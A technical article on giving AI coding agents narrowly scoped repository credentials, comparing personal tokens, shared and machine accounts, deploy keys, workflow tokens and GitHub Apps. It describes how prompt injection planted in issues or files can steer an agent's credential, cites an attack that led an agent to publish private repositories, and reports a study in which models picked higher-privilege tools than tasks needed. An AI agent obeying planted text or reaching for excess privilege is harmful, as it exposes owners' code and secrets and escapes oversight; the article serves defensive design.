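# Least-privilege identities for AI agents that write to several repositories

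## How an AI agent gets permission to change a repository

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses the steps, and carries them out by running commands and editing files. Organisations use these agents to fix bugs, update old code and write new features, often with nobody watching. The software developer Simon Willison describes a common kind that checks out the code in a hosted environment, works on it there and submits the result as a proposed change.

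To change a repository, an AI agent needs a credential, which is a secret that a program presents to show that it is allowed access. A *least-privilege identity* is a separate account for the agent, with a credential that covers the current task and as little else as possible. Limiting what the credential covers matters most when a task involves several repositories, because a mistake or an attacker can change any repository the credential covers.

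### Repositories, branches and pull requests

Most software teams track their code with a program called Git. GitHub's *About Git* defines a repository as all of a project's files and folders, along with each file's revision history. The history consists of snapshots called commits. A branch is a line of development made up of commits. The main branch usually holds the version the team treats as current, and developers do their unfinished work on side branches so that it doesn't disrupt anyone else's work.

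Cloning a repository copies all of it, including its history, to another machine. An agent can then work on the copy, and a push sends the new commits back to the shared repository. The shared repository is usually on a *Git host*, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that stores repositories and controls who can read or change them.

Hosts add a feature that Git lacks, the pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request). It is a proposal to bring the commits of one branch into another. Colleagues read the change, comment on it, and accept or reject it. Merging puts the accepted commits into the target branch.

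### Where the host checks the credential

An agent goes through the same steps as a person. It connects to the host through Git commands and through the host's API, which lets software use features such as pull requests. It can use one secret for both, such as an access token, which GitHub's glossary defines as a substitute for a password for Git operations over HTTPS and for the API.

| Step | Where it happens | What the host checks |
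|---|---|---|
| Clone | Between the agent's machine and the host | For a private repository, whether the caller may read it; anyone may clone a public one |
| Create a branch, edit files, commit | On the agent's machine | Nothing |
| Push | Between the agent's machine and the host | Whether the caller may write to this repository, and whether any rule on the branch forbids the push |
| Open a pull request | On the host, usually through its API | Whether the caller may open one here |
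| Merge | On the host | Whether the caller may merge, and whether the change satisfies the rules on the target branch |

Nearly all of the agent's work falls in the second row, where there is no check. The host has no record of which commands the agent ran or which files it opened, and it receives the change only when the agent pushes. If an administrator cancels the credential an hour after the agent clones the repository, the agent can no longer push with it, but the clone remains, with the full history. In this respect read access is harder to take back than write access, since a team can undo a bad commit.

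Write access normally covers a whole repository, so a caller who can push to a side branch can also push to the main branch unless a rule forbids it. On GitHub, an administrator can set such a rule by making the main branch a *protected branch*, which can block overwriting, deletion, and merges that lack the required reviews or tests. Until such a rule exists, the host doesn't restrict an agent to opening pull requests, even if that is all the agent has done so far.

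### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, *authorisation* determines what they may do, and *attribution* determines whose name is recorded on the change. People confuse the three, mostly because a human developer with one account uses it for all of them.

An agent's changes can easily be recorded under a person's name, even when every check works as designed. Suppose a developer pastes her own credential into an agent's settings. When the agent pushes a change, the host authenticates it as her, authorises the push because she may write to that repository, and records the push under her name. Nobody who reads the log later can tell her work from the agent's.

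A useful record therefore needs to name both the *acting account*, under which the host records an action, and the *requester*, the person or automated trigger that gave the agent its task. In the developer's case, both names are the developer's, so the record does not mention the agent.

Every Git commit carries an author's name, which Git takes from the settings of the machine that makes the commit, and anyone can enter any name there. The host can identify the account that pushed the commit from the credential it checked, but the author's name proves nothing by itself. A cryptographic signature partly solves this problem. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the company's coding agent now signs every commit it makes, and the host marks those commits as Verified, which gives a reader grounds to believe that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered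 it since. The change also lets the agent work in repositories that accept only signed commits, which it couldn't do before. Somebody still has to arrange a separate record of who asked for the work.

### Least privilege as four questions

The US standards agency NIST collects several definitions of least privilege. By the one in NIST's *least privilege* that fits best here, a system should restrict the access of users, or of processes acting on their behalf, to the "minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". An agent at work for a requester is plainly a process of that sort. For a credential that writes to repositories, the definition comes down to four questions:

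1. Which repositories can it reach?
2. Which actions does it allow there?
3. For how long does it work?
4. Who can stop it before then?

Limits on which repositories a credential covers and which actions it allows follow directly from the definition of least privilege. A time limit follows too, because a task needs no access once it has ended. *Critical Controls*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), similarly suggests "just-in-time" access, in which users can reach privileged accounts and resources only for a specific timeframe. The power to revoke a credential early is less obviously part of least privilege, but it belongs with the other limits because people set those in advance and sometimes get them wrong.

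Organisations rarely get close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. It also cites a vendor's finding that accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, though this figure comes from a single company's data and may not apply elsewhere.

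No fixed set of permissions suits every task. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad credential from its user. The assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and it can use them on any repository that is open to the user. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools on that repository. A credential limited to those tools would be enough for that task, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Whoever sets the permissions at the start therefore has to grant either more access than most tasks need or too little for some.

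An agent can start with narrow permissions and have a person approve each extension, but people tire of this. Parkinson and colleagues report one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a check that nearly always ends in approval is a weak basis for a security design. An organisation also can't give an agent broad permissions and rely on it to use only the ones it needs. In a 544-scenario test cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 language-model agents chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases. The remaining option is to have something outside the agent set its limits afresh for each task.

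### Why an agent's credential is riskier than a script's

For years, teams have given write credentials to scripts that update version numbers or reformat files, and the same four questions apply to those scripts. An agent differs in how it chooses its next step. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, observes that programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software beforehand, whereas an agent can decide its workflow as it goes, partly from the material it reads.

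*Prompt injection* exploits this. It is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Kim and colleagues call it direct when the attacker can add text to the agent's own input, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the agent will fetch later, such as a web page or a document. For a coding agent that could be a comment in a source file, the manual of an outside package, or an issue, which is a report or request that people file against a repository. On GitHub anyone can file an issue against a public repository. A fixed script that comes across a planted instruction in an issue will, at worst, copy it somewhere. An agent may carry it out, with whatever permissions its credential has. (Scripts have injection flaws as well, but those are bugs, and a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. Reading text and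 acting on it is what an agent is for.)

So anyone who can put text in front of the agent has some chance of steering how it uses its credential, without stealing it. Kim and colleagues list attacks that reached private GitHub repositories in this way among the recent incidents that prompted their survey. The chance of success depends on the model and the defences around it. The damage depends on what the credential allows, which the organisation can decide beforehand. Restricting the credential also limits the damage in the probably more frequent case where there is no attack and the agent misreads its instructions.

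### Why agents work across repositories

Many organisations split their software into dozens or thousands of repositories that depend on one another. A team that changes a shared component has to change whatever uses it, so a single task can involve several repositories. Scoping an agent's permissions would be fairly easy if each task stayed inside one repository.

Spotify's experience shows why this work has gone to agents. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, its developers were spending more and more time on maintenance, so the company built a system to make the same change across hundreds or thousands of components at once. That system has merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests, the vast majority with no human involved. Its scripts handled simple changes well but broke on harder ones, such as replacing one way of calling a service with another, because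 thousands of components contain many unusual cases. Spotify then replaced the scripts that made the code changes with a language-model agent called Honk. By March 2026, Honk was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, according to a talk by two Spotify engineers reported in InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a project in which a team used Honk to help move thousands of users of its datasets to new versions. The team estimated that this saved ten weeks of engineering work.

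Spotify adopted an agent because it could handle code that script writers had not foreseen, but the same flexibility makes the agent vulnerable to planted instructions.

Vendors now sell work across repositories as a standard feature. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) put Copilot Projects into public preview, noting that "a feature can span several repositories". A user describes a goal and adds the relevant repositories, and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs and returns results such as pull requests for review. *Development environments for cloud agents* announced a similar feature for Cursor's coding tool, a single environment that contains all the repositories an agent needs and can be reused in later sessions. Reusing an environment is convenient, but it makes it easy to leave an agent with access to repositories that only an earlier task needed.

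According to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), the share of pull requests that began with an agent rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, when there were 110 million of them. At that rate, an organisation can't expect a person to work out the permissions for every task, so the limits have to come from a system that somebody has set up properly once.

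### A worked example: 120, 20 and 6 repositories

Suppose an organisation has 120 repositories on GitHub and will only ever let its agent work on 20 of them. The other 100 hold things it wants to keep away from agents, such as payroll code and the scripts that run its servers. A developer asks the agent to change a function in a shared library and update the five services that use it. The task involves 6 repositories, takes 40 minutes, and ends in pull requests that people review.

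Here the agent must read the code, push a new branch and open a pull request in each of six repositories. It doesn't need to merge anything, delete anything or change settings. It needs this access for 40 minutes, plus some slack in case a test runs slowly. Review may take days, but the agent needs no access during that time. If a reviewer wants a correction, that is a new task with its own short period of access. The developer may notice after ten minutes that the agent is rewriting the wrong function, so someone available must be able to stop this task, preferably without halting every other agent in the organisation.

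A credential for all 120 repositories would cover 114 that the task never touches, and if it lasted a year, it would work for about 13,000 times as long as the job takes. Few security reviewers would approve it. The more likely mistake is to issue a credential for the 20 approved repositories, which looks careful because the organisation did approve them. But that approval covers everywhere the agent may ever work, and an administrator might revisit it a few times a year. Today's request involves only six of those repositories. With a credential for all 20, an instruction planted in one service's issues could still lead the agent to write to 14 repositories that have nothing to do with the library.

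## Choosing the account the agent acts as

The organisation with 120 repositories has to decide which account its agent will use to push to the six it needs. On GitHub, the agent can use a developer's account, an account shared with other people and programs, or an ordinary user account of its own. It can also work without a user account by using a deploy key, the workflow token built into GitHub Actions (GitHub's service for running automated jobs), or a GitHub App, which is a registered program with its own identity and permissions. The choice affects how narrowly access can be limited, as well as which name appears in the log. Some of these credentials can't be restricted to six repositories or to 40 minutes.

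### A developer's own account

People who automate something on GitHub often start with a *personal access token*, a credential that a user creates so that a program can act as that user, as Bos notes in *GitHub access tokens explained*. GitHub offers two kinds. A *classic* token reaches every repository its owner can reach, and its permissions come in broad bundles. The bundle for reading private code also lets a program change the code and the repository's settings. A *fine-grained* token covers only the repositories its owner picks, all within one organisation or user account, and has separate permissions for actions such as writing code and opening pull requests. Either kind can have no expiry date, unless the organisation sets a maximum lifetime.

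Organisation owners also have much more control over fine-grained tokens than over classic ones. They can require approval for each fine-grained token, see it in a list and revoke it. They can't see individual classic tokens. According to GitHub, they can cancel a classic token only if they know its secret value, but they can bar all classic tokens from the organisation, and if they enforce single sign-on, they can withdraw a single token's access.

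Some tools ask the developer to sign in to GitHub instead of pasting a token. If the tool is an OAuth app, it acts as the developer who authorised it and can reach every repository she can until somebody revokes its access. GitHub records the app's actions as her own, with no sign that an app was involved. The tool's API requests also count towards her limit of 5,000 an hour, so a busy agent can delay her other tools.

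Borrowing a developer's account requires no extra seat. It is also safe in one respect, because her tokens stop working when she leaves and loses her access. But the agent then stops too, perhaps halfway through a migration that other teams depend on.

### How far stolen user tokens reached in autumn 2026

Two attack campaigns in the autumn of 2026 illustrate how much access a user's token can give. Both used GitHub users' stolen credentials, and neither targeted AI agents.

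The security company Wiz had been tracking the earlier attack, called Gheist, since 15 September. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports more than 13,500 planted branches from more than 850 compromised accounts, or roughly 16 branches per account. The number of repositories may be lower, because the count is of branches. They ranged from hobby projects to companies' private repositories. The attackers' tool went through every repository a stolen token could open and added an automated job that printed the repository's stored secrets into a log, which the tool then downloaded. The commits carried the name of the token's owner. In some companies the tool used the tokens of automation accounts as well as those of users.

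Since July, GitHub has held suspicious jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, which limited the attack there. Every public Gheist job that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. The jobs ran in private repositories, which have no such hold.

The other campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November. Bailey's *wfx-loot* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories, about 13 per account, in which the attacker opened a pull request to test for write access. The program that steals secrets ran in at least 1,835 repositories. Zorz's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) adds that 10,431 of the pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account didn't own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member, so about one in six of the probed repositories belonged to someone else.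 The true reach was probably larger, because the program had settings for private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

These figures show what happens after a token is stolen, which is the same whether the token was in a developer's settings file or an agent's. An agent that runs on a developer's classic token has all of her access. The figures don't measure how often thieves steal agents' credentials.

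How long a token lasted mattered as well as which repositories it could reach. Some of the Gheist tokens that Wiz could trace had leaked in earlier compromises, including the March compromise of the Trivy security scanner, and still worked about six months later. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless to Gheist by then, though an attacker could still have used it during that hour to do damage in any repository it covered.

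### What a shared account loses

Some teams set up a shared account to avoid depending on one developer. Suppose the organisation's shared account is called platform-team. Eight engineers know its password, a nightly release script uses it to write to 90 repositories, and someone gives the agent a token for it too.

The account has to keep write access to all 90 repositories because the script needs it. If the agent has a classic token, it can also write to all 90, though its task involves only six. A fine-grained token would limit the agent to those six, but administrators still couldn't reduce the account's own access without breaking the nightly release. Any of the eight engineers could also create a token with wider access later.

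An administrator can stop the agent without stopping other programs only if it has its own token. If it shares one with the release script, revoking that token stops both. For this reason, Atlassian's *HTTP access tokens* recommends a separate token for each program that connects to Bitbucket, Atlassian's Git host. But if an administrator sees the platform-team account doing something alarming and can't tell which token is responsible, the quickest remedy is to suspend the account, which stops everything that uses it.

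In the log, the eight engineers, the script and the agent all appear as platform-team. An investigator may be able to tell the tokens apart, but if somebody signed in with the password, the investigator can't tell from the log which of the eight engineers it was.

A shared account also weakens review, though less obviously. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, which is meant to ensure that a second person reviews the change. But GitHub compares accounts, so an engineer who can use both platform-team and her own account can write a change under the shared name and approve it under her own. An agent that holds the shared account's credential could likewise approve a change that the engineer using the agent had just proposed. Giving the agent its own account distinguishes it from the engineers it works with, but the person who asked it for a change may still be able to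 approve that change.

When one of the eight engineers leaves, closing her own account doesn't end her access to platform-team, because she still knows its password. Her colleagues have to change the password, replace every token she might have copied, and update the script and the agent, ideally on the day she goes. If the agent had been using her personal account instead, it would have lost access when that account was closed.

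### A machine user

A *machine user* is an ordinary user account that software operates instead of a person. If only the agent uses it, it solves most of the problems of the shared account. It has its own name in the log, and administrators can give it access to only the 20 approved repositories. It also keeps working after the employee who set it up leaves, provided that somebody else has access to the password and recovery details.

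A machine user takes a paid seat on GitHub Enterprise, and its password is one more secret to guard. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* allows machine users for automation but notes that the terms of service forbid registering accounts automatically, so a company can't create a new account for each task.

The token then determines how narrow the agent's access can be. A classic token lets the agent reach everything the machine user can. A fine-grained token can cover just the six repositories, but it doesn't work for an outside collaborator, meaning someone with access to particular repositories who hasn't joined the organisation. The machine user therefore has to be a full member, and members can normally read all the organisation's repositories unless an owner has changed that setting. The fine-grained token keeps the agent from using this extra access, but anyone who signs in with the machine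 user's password gets all of it.

Fine-grained tokens are also a poor fit for short tasks. A person creates them on GitHub's website and sets their lifetime in days. The minimum of one day is 36 times as long as the 40-minute task in the example. Each user can have up to 50, and GitHub directs anyone who needs more, or who is building automation, to a GitHub App.

### Deploy keys and the built-in workflow token

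A *deploy key* is an SSH key that GitHub attaches to one repository instead of to a user. It has no expiry date and keeps working after its creator leaves, but if it was created with a personal access token, deleting that token also deletes the key. Deploy keys are read-only by default. According to GitHub, a deploy key with write access can do what a member with admin access can.

A deploy key is reasonable for one server that fetches one repository. The agent in the example would need six keys, since GitHub doesn't allow the same deploy key on two repositories. It would need another credential to open the pull requests, because a deploy key works for Git commands and not for the API.

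The workflow token looks more promising. GitHub creates this token, called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, when an automated job starts in GitHub Actions, and it stops working when the job ends. Nobody has to store it, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts at most six hours. It can't be revoked by hand, but it rarely lasts long enough for that to matter.

The token covers only the repository that contains the workflow, the file that defines the job. As GitHub explains, turning on Actions installs a GitHub App on that repository, and the token belongs to that App. The workflow's author can adjust what the token may do there, but no setting extends it to another repository. If the agent runs as a job in the shared library's repository, it can change the library but can't push to any of the five services. Starting a separate job in each service would produce five more tokens, each limited to its own repository,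 so no single job could make the whole change.

A push made with the workflow token also doesn't start other workflows, with a few exceptions, so the tests that normally run on each push don't run on the agent's. GitHub set this limit to prevent jobs from triggering one another endlessly. GitHub's own system for running agents as workflows has the same gaps. According to *Authentication*, part of GitHub's manual, an agent needs a personal access token or a GitHub App to read several repositories, write to another repository, or start tests on a pull request.

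Anyone who stole a developer's classic token could reach every other repository the developer can open. Many teams will still be tempted to fill the gap by saving such a token in the repository's secrets, which both of the autumn's campaigns targeted.

### A GitHub App

A GitHub App gets access to an organisation through an *installation*, in which an owner or a repository administrator picks the repositories it may reach. The App can then obtain *installation tokens*, which expire after an hour and can cover only some of those repositories and some of the App's permissions. For the library change, one token can cover the six repositories, with permission to write code and open pull requests. Of the six choices of account, only this one gives the agent a single credential that covers exactly those repositories and expires in about the time the task takes.

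The log shows the App's own bot, under the name the App's creator chose. The bot doesn't take up a paid GitHub seat, and it has no password, so nobody can sign in as it. The App keeps working after the person who installed it leaves. Whoever runs the App can revoke a single token through the API before it expires. An administrator can remove one repository from the installation, which stops existing tokens from working there, or uninstall the App, which disables all its tokens in that organisation.

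An App has practical drawbacks. Somebody has to register it and write or adopt code that requests new tokens, because each token expires after an hour and a task may run longer. Bos found that most outside tools need a finished token and can't produce one from an App's details. The App obtains its tokens with a private *signing key*, which doesn't expire. Anyone who steals this key can request tokens for everything in the installation, so the benefit of one-hour tokens depends on keeping the key away from the agent.

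| Account and credential | Repositories in reach | Lifetime | Who can revoke it | When its creator leaves | Paid seat | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account, classic token | All that the developer can reach | No fixed end, unless the developer sets one; removed after a year unused | The developer; owners only with the token's value or by wider blocks | Stops when the developer loses access | No extra seat | The developer |
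| Shared account, classic token | All that the account can reach | Same | Anyone who can sign in; owners as above | Keeps working, and the leaver may still have the password | One | The shared account |
| Machine user, classic token | All that the machine user can reach | Same | Whoever runs the account; owners as above | Keeps working while the account has access | One | The machine user |
| Machine user, fine-grained token | Chosen repositories of one organisation | One day to a year, or no end | Whoever runs the account; the organisation's owners | Keeps working while the account has access | One | The machine user |
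| Deploy key | One | No end | Repository administrators; owners can disable all deploy keys | Keeps working | None | No account of the agent's own |
| Built-in workflow token | The one that contains the workflow | Until the job ends | Nobody by hand | Not affected | None | The GitHub Actions bot |
| GitHub App, installation token | Any chosen part of the installation | One hour | Whoever runs the App; owners by uninstalling it | Keeps working | None | The App's bot |

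A developer can also use a fine-grained token on her own account. It has the reach and lifetime given in the fourth row, but the log shows her name, and the token stops working when she loses access.

### When something simpler will do

A GitHub App is too much trouble for some jobs. GitHub considers personal access tokens suitable for trying out the API and for short-lived scripts. They also suit a developer who watches while an agent works on one repository. She can create a fine-grained token for that repository alone, with permission to push code and open pull requests, and set it to expire the next day. If the token leaks, whoever has it can write only to that repository, and for a day at most.

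An App might even be worse for her. If she registered one and kept its signing key on her laptop, she would replace a token that expires tomorrow with a key that never expires. With the simpler choice, she gives up attribution, since the agent's pushes appear under her name. That is tolerable if she reads every change before it goes out and her colleagues know she works this way.

If the agent runs as a job inside a single repository and doesn't need to trigger further tests, the built-in workflow token is better still, because it leaves nothing to store or leak afterwards. These simpler choices become less suitable once the agent runs unattended, works for several people, or needs a second repository that another team maintains. When any of these happens, it is a good time to move to an App, before people's scripts and habits depend on somebody's personal token.

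### GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps

The other large hosts all let an agent have a credential that doesn't belong to a person, but they differ in how finely an organisation can limit it. GitLab, which calls a repository and its surroundings a project, has *service accounts*, user accounts for software. According to GitLab's *Service accounts*, they take no paid seat, can't sign in through the website and are available on every plan. The free plan allows up to 100 for each top-level group of projects on GitLab.com, and the paid plans have no limit. (GitLab also has a composite identity, which links a service account to the person asking.)

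A service account can access the projects and groups it belongs to, and can have a different role in each. It authenticates with a personal access token that expires at midnight on a chosen date, by default 365 days ahead. An organisation that wants the agent's access to last only 40 minutes has to revoke the token when the task ends. To limit the agent to six projects, the organisation has to change the account's memberships or create another account.

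GitLab also has tokens that belong to a single project. GitLab's *Project access tokens* explains that each token comes with a bot user, which has the token's name and doesn't use a licensed seat. A maintainer or owner of the project can revoke the token. Six projects would need six tokens, and the record would show six different bots. A group access token covers a whole group and also creates its own bot user. It suits the example only if the library and the five services are the only projects in their group.

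Bitbucket Cloud has no special account type for software. Atlassian's *Support for service or bot accounts in Bitbucket Cloud*, last updated in February 2025, suggests signing up an ordinary user instead, which amounts to a machine user. The alternative is an access token tied to one repository, to a project (on Bitbucket, a set of repositories), or to the whole workspace that an organisation's projects share. Atlassian's *Access Tokens* says that these tokens belong to no user and that people shouldn't share them. Project and workspace tokens require the Premium plan. No single token can be limited to six chosen repositories, so the organisation must either issue six tokens or accept one that gives the agent more access than it needs. Atlassian also limits each workspace to 25 tokens. If repository tokens count towards that limit, four tasks of this size would use 24.

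Bitbucket tokens used to last until somebody revoked them. Atlassian now requires an expiry period for new tokens, within limits that the workspace's administrator sets. Anyone who takes over a workspace should check it for tokens created before that change.

In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code host, an agent can act as a *service principal*, an identity for a program, or as a *managed identity*, for which Azure looks after the secret. Both come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and neither can sign in as a person would. According to Microsoft's *Use service principals & managed identities*, each service principal, unlike a GitHub App's bot, needs a licence in every organisation that adds it. Administrators grant permissions to the identity directly or through groups, and it must come from the same Entra directory as the organisation. Its access tokens last about an hour, much as on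 GitHub. Because the permissions belong to the identity, an organisation that wants different limits for different tasks has to change them each time or keep several identities.

Jobs that run in Azure's own pipelines can now avoid stored secrets altogether. Microsoft's *You can now use the Azure DevOps Service Connection* (2026) announced in August that a pipeline can authenticate as an Entra identity instead of using a personal access token. Another benefit, according to Microsoft, is that each pipeline can have its own permissions, whereas many previously relied on those of a shared build account.

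### One App for all agents, or several

An organisation that chooses GitHub Apps still has to decide how many to register. Registering one is the least work, and each token can have narrower access than the App. But an App can be installed only once in an organisation, so all the agents that use it share one list of repositories and one maximum set of permissions.

Suppose the organisation adds an agent that sorts and labels issues in all 120 repositories. GitHub Apps can manage issues without access to code, so this agent doesn't need it. If it shares an App with the code-writing agent, that App must be installed on all 120 repositories with permission to write code. The tokens for each task may still be narrow, but anyone who stole the App's signing key could rewrite the payroll code, which no agent was meant to touch. With two Apps, the issue-sorting App's key gives access to issues in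 all 120 repositories but to no code, and the code-writing App's key gives access to only 20 repositories. The log also shows two different bots, and an administrator can uninstall one App without stopping the other.

The manual for GitHub's agent workflows describes a similar arrangement, in which one App posts comments and another handles the remaining output. Bos describes a client where each team has its own App, installed only on that team's repositories. This also avoids sharing one App's keys between teams, a practice GitHub (2024) advises against.

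GitHub allows a user or organisation to register up to 100 Apps, though it may install any number. That is enough for one App per role in most companies, but a firm with 40 teams and three kinds of agent would need 120 to give every combination its own App. According to Bos, the limit doesn't apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves. Each App also brings another signing key to protect and another installation to set up by hand. It makes sense to register a new App when a group of agents needs different permissions or a different set of repositories, or when a different team runs them. Tasks that differ only in which of the 20 approved repositories they involve can share an App, because the installation token can be limited to the repositories each task needs.

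## Choosing the repositories and permissions

A GitHub App can have narrow access, but GitHub doesn't narrow it automatically. A program that requests a token without naming repositories or permissions gets all the access the App has in that organisation. People therefore have to set the limits, either when they register the App, when they install it, or each time a program requests a token.

### Registration, installation and token

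A newly registered GitHub App has no permissions. Its developer selects the permissions it will request, such as reading issues or writing code, and GitHub recommends selecting only the minimum it needs. When an organisation installs the App, an owner sees the requested permissions, grants them, and chooses which repositories the App can access.

| Layer | Who decides | What it limits | How often it changes |
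|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The App's developer | The permissions any installation can have | Rarely |
| Installation | The organisation's owner | The repositories, and the permissions the owner has approved | Perhaps a few times a year |
| Token | The program that requests it | The repositories and permissions for one task | With every task |

According to GitHub, a token can't cover a repository that the installation lacks or carry a permission that the App lacks. In the notation of sets, where ∩ means "in both" and × means "every combination of", a token's access is:

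(repositories in the installation ∩ repositories requested) × (permissions in the installation ∩ permissions requested)

Permissions also have levels, and a token can't exceed its App's level. An App that may only read test results can't obtain a token that changes them. In the organisation with 120 repositories, the installation covers the 20 approved ones. If a planted instruction led a program to request a token for the payroll code, GitHub wouldn't issue one, because the installation doesn't cover payroll.

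An organisation that limits each task's token still needs to limit the installation's repositories and permissions, because someone who stole the signing key could request tokens with all the access the installation allows.

None of the three layers depends on who made the request. GitHub checks an installation token against the App's permissions, without checking whether the person who asked for the change could have made it herself.

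### Selected repositories or all of them

On the installation's settings page, the owner chooses between "All repositories" and "Only select repositories". "All repositories" also includes every repository that the organisation creates later. If the organisation in the example adds two repositories a month, an App with this setting will reach 144 after a year, and nobody will have decided whether an agent should have access to the newest 24. New repositories may also be the least protected, since their teams may not have set any branch rules yet.

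When an App is installed on selected repositories, GitHub automatically adds a new repository only if the App created it. A coding agent without permission to create repositories therefore can't extend its own list this way. When a team splits one service into two, the agent can't work on the new repository until the owner adds it. That is a nuisance, but the team will notice and ask for a fix, whereas nobody complains about access an agent doesn't use.

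An auditor can check the setting without opening each page. GitHub's API returns a `repository_selection` field for every installation, and its value is "selected" if the owner chose particular repositories. The reply to a token request contains the same field, which is also worth checking because if the request omits the repository names by mistake, the token still works and covers all 20.

A request can name up to 500 repositories, so a migration across 2,000 would need at least four tokens. Smaller batches are safer than leaving out the list, which would produce one token for the whole installation, and they also suit the one-hour lifetime better.

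According to GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations*, a token for a group also covers the projects in it. The token would presumably cover any project moved into the group later, too.

### What a coding agent is likely to need

GitHub has several dozen permissions, most of them with separate read and write levels. A coding agent needs only a few.

| Permission and level | What it covers | When a coding agent needs it |
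|---|---|---|
| Metadata, read | Searching repositories, listing collaborators, basic details of a repository | Always |
| Contents, write | Files, commits, branches, downloads, releases and merges | To push code |
| Pull requests, write | Pull requests and their comments, labels, assignees and merges | To open a pull request |
| Checks, read | Results of tests and other checks on the code | To respond to a failed test |
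| Actions, read | Automated jobs and the files they produce | To find out why a job failed |
| Issues, write | Issues and their comments, labels, assignees and milestones | To reply on the issue that prompted the task |

Metadata involves no real decision, because GitHub turns on read access to it whenever an App has any other permission on a repository.

Contents deserves the most thought. An administrator may think of it as permission to push a branch, since an App needs it to use Git at all. The same permission lets the agent delete a colleague's branch, or publish a release that other systems download and install. It also covers merging. GitHub has no narrower permission for an agent that should push only to side branches. (An App that only ever edits one file, such as a list of version numbers, can ask for the "single file" permission instead.)

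Write access to pull requests also covers merging them. Nirmata's *GitHub App Permissions* describes an App that opens pull requests with automated fixes, and lists merging them as a use of this permission. The agent in the example needs both the Contents and Pull requests permissions, so only branch rules and required review can stop it from merging its own work.

The agent doesn't need the Issues permission to comment on its own pull requests, because the Pull requests permission covers those comments. It needs Issues only if it has to write on an issue, for instance to tell the developer who filed it that the work is ready.

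### Permissions to refuse by default

*Administration* covers creating and deleting repositories, changing their settings and managing their collaborators. The settings include the rules that protect the main branch, so an agent with this permission could remove the review requirement meant to restrain it. It could also invite an outsider to a private repository. Some teams grant Administration only because their agent has to create repositories. GitHub now has a separate "Repository creation" permission that allows this without Administration's other powers.

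An agent doesn't need the *Secrets* permission to update a function in a library. This permission lets a program manage the passwords and keys that a repository stores for its automated jobs. GitHub's API doesn't reveal the stored values, but the program can replace or delete them, which could break a deployment or send it to the wrong place.

*Workflows* lets a program change the files in `.github/workflows`, which define a repository's automated jobs. These jobs can use the stored secrets, which is how the Gheist attackers obtained the secrets. Without the Workflows permission, an agent with write access to Contents can't push changes to those files. However, many existing jobs run scripts from elsewhere in the repository, such as its test script, and an agent that edits one of these scripts can still change what the job does.

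*Organisation permissions* apply to the whole organisation, so limiting an agent to six repositories doesn't narrow them. They include permissions to manage members, organisation-wide secrets, the machines that run automated jobs, and personal access tokens. Another covers the settings of GitHub's own coding agent. A coding task hardly ever requires any of these, and an agent with some of them could give itself or others more access.

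Leaving these permissions out of the App's registration is better than leaving them out of each token, because omitting Administration from a token request protects only one task. If the App never had that permission, nobody can use the App to get a token with it, even with a stolen signing key. A job that needs to edit workflow files can have its own App.

### Permissions for the six-repository task

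For the library change, the token needs to cover the library and the five services, with write access to Contents and Pull requests, plus the read access to Metadata that comes with them. If the agent has to wait for tests that run on GitHub and fix any failures, it also needs read access to Checks, and perhaps to Actions for the logs. It needs neither of these if it can run the tests on its own machine.

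Suppose the developer also wants the agent to check whether ten more of the approved repositories call the old function, without changing them. A single GitHub token can't give write access to six repositories and read-only access to the other ten. A token request takes one list of repositories and one set of permissions, and GitHub applies the whole set to every repository on the list. A single token for all 16 would therefore let the agent write to ten repositories that it only needs to read.

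The task therefore needs two tokens. One grants the permissions above on the six repositories, and the other grants read access to Contents and Metadata on the ten. The software around the agent has to present the right token for each repository, which takes some extra work.

An installation, like a token, has one set of permissions for all its repositories. Suppose three of the ten repositories are outside the 20 that the organisation approved. The owner could add them to the installation, but the App would then be able to write to them, even if every token it requested were read-only. A second App that can only read code would avoid this. For a single search, it may be simpler to have a person check those three repositories.

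Read access also carries a risk when an agent combines it with write access elsewhere. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. They propose that no agent should be able to combine, in one session, text from outsiders, sensitive data and a way to send data out. Under that rule, if one of the five services were public, the agent that updates it shouldn't read ten private repositories. The developer could have another agent search those in a separate session.

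### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

An organisation needs to choose an agent's permissions carefully because an agent with broad permissions may use ones it doesn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 11 models often did this. Each of the 544 scenarios gave the model a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had ordinary privileges, and the other three had more, for example because they acted as an administrator or skipped an approval step. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a failure of restraint whenever a model used a stronger tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

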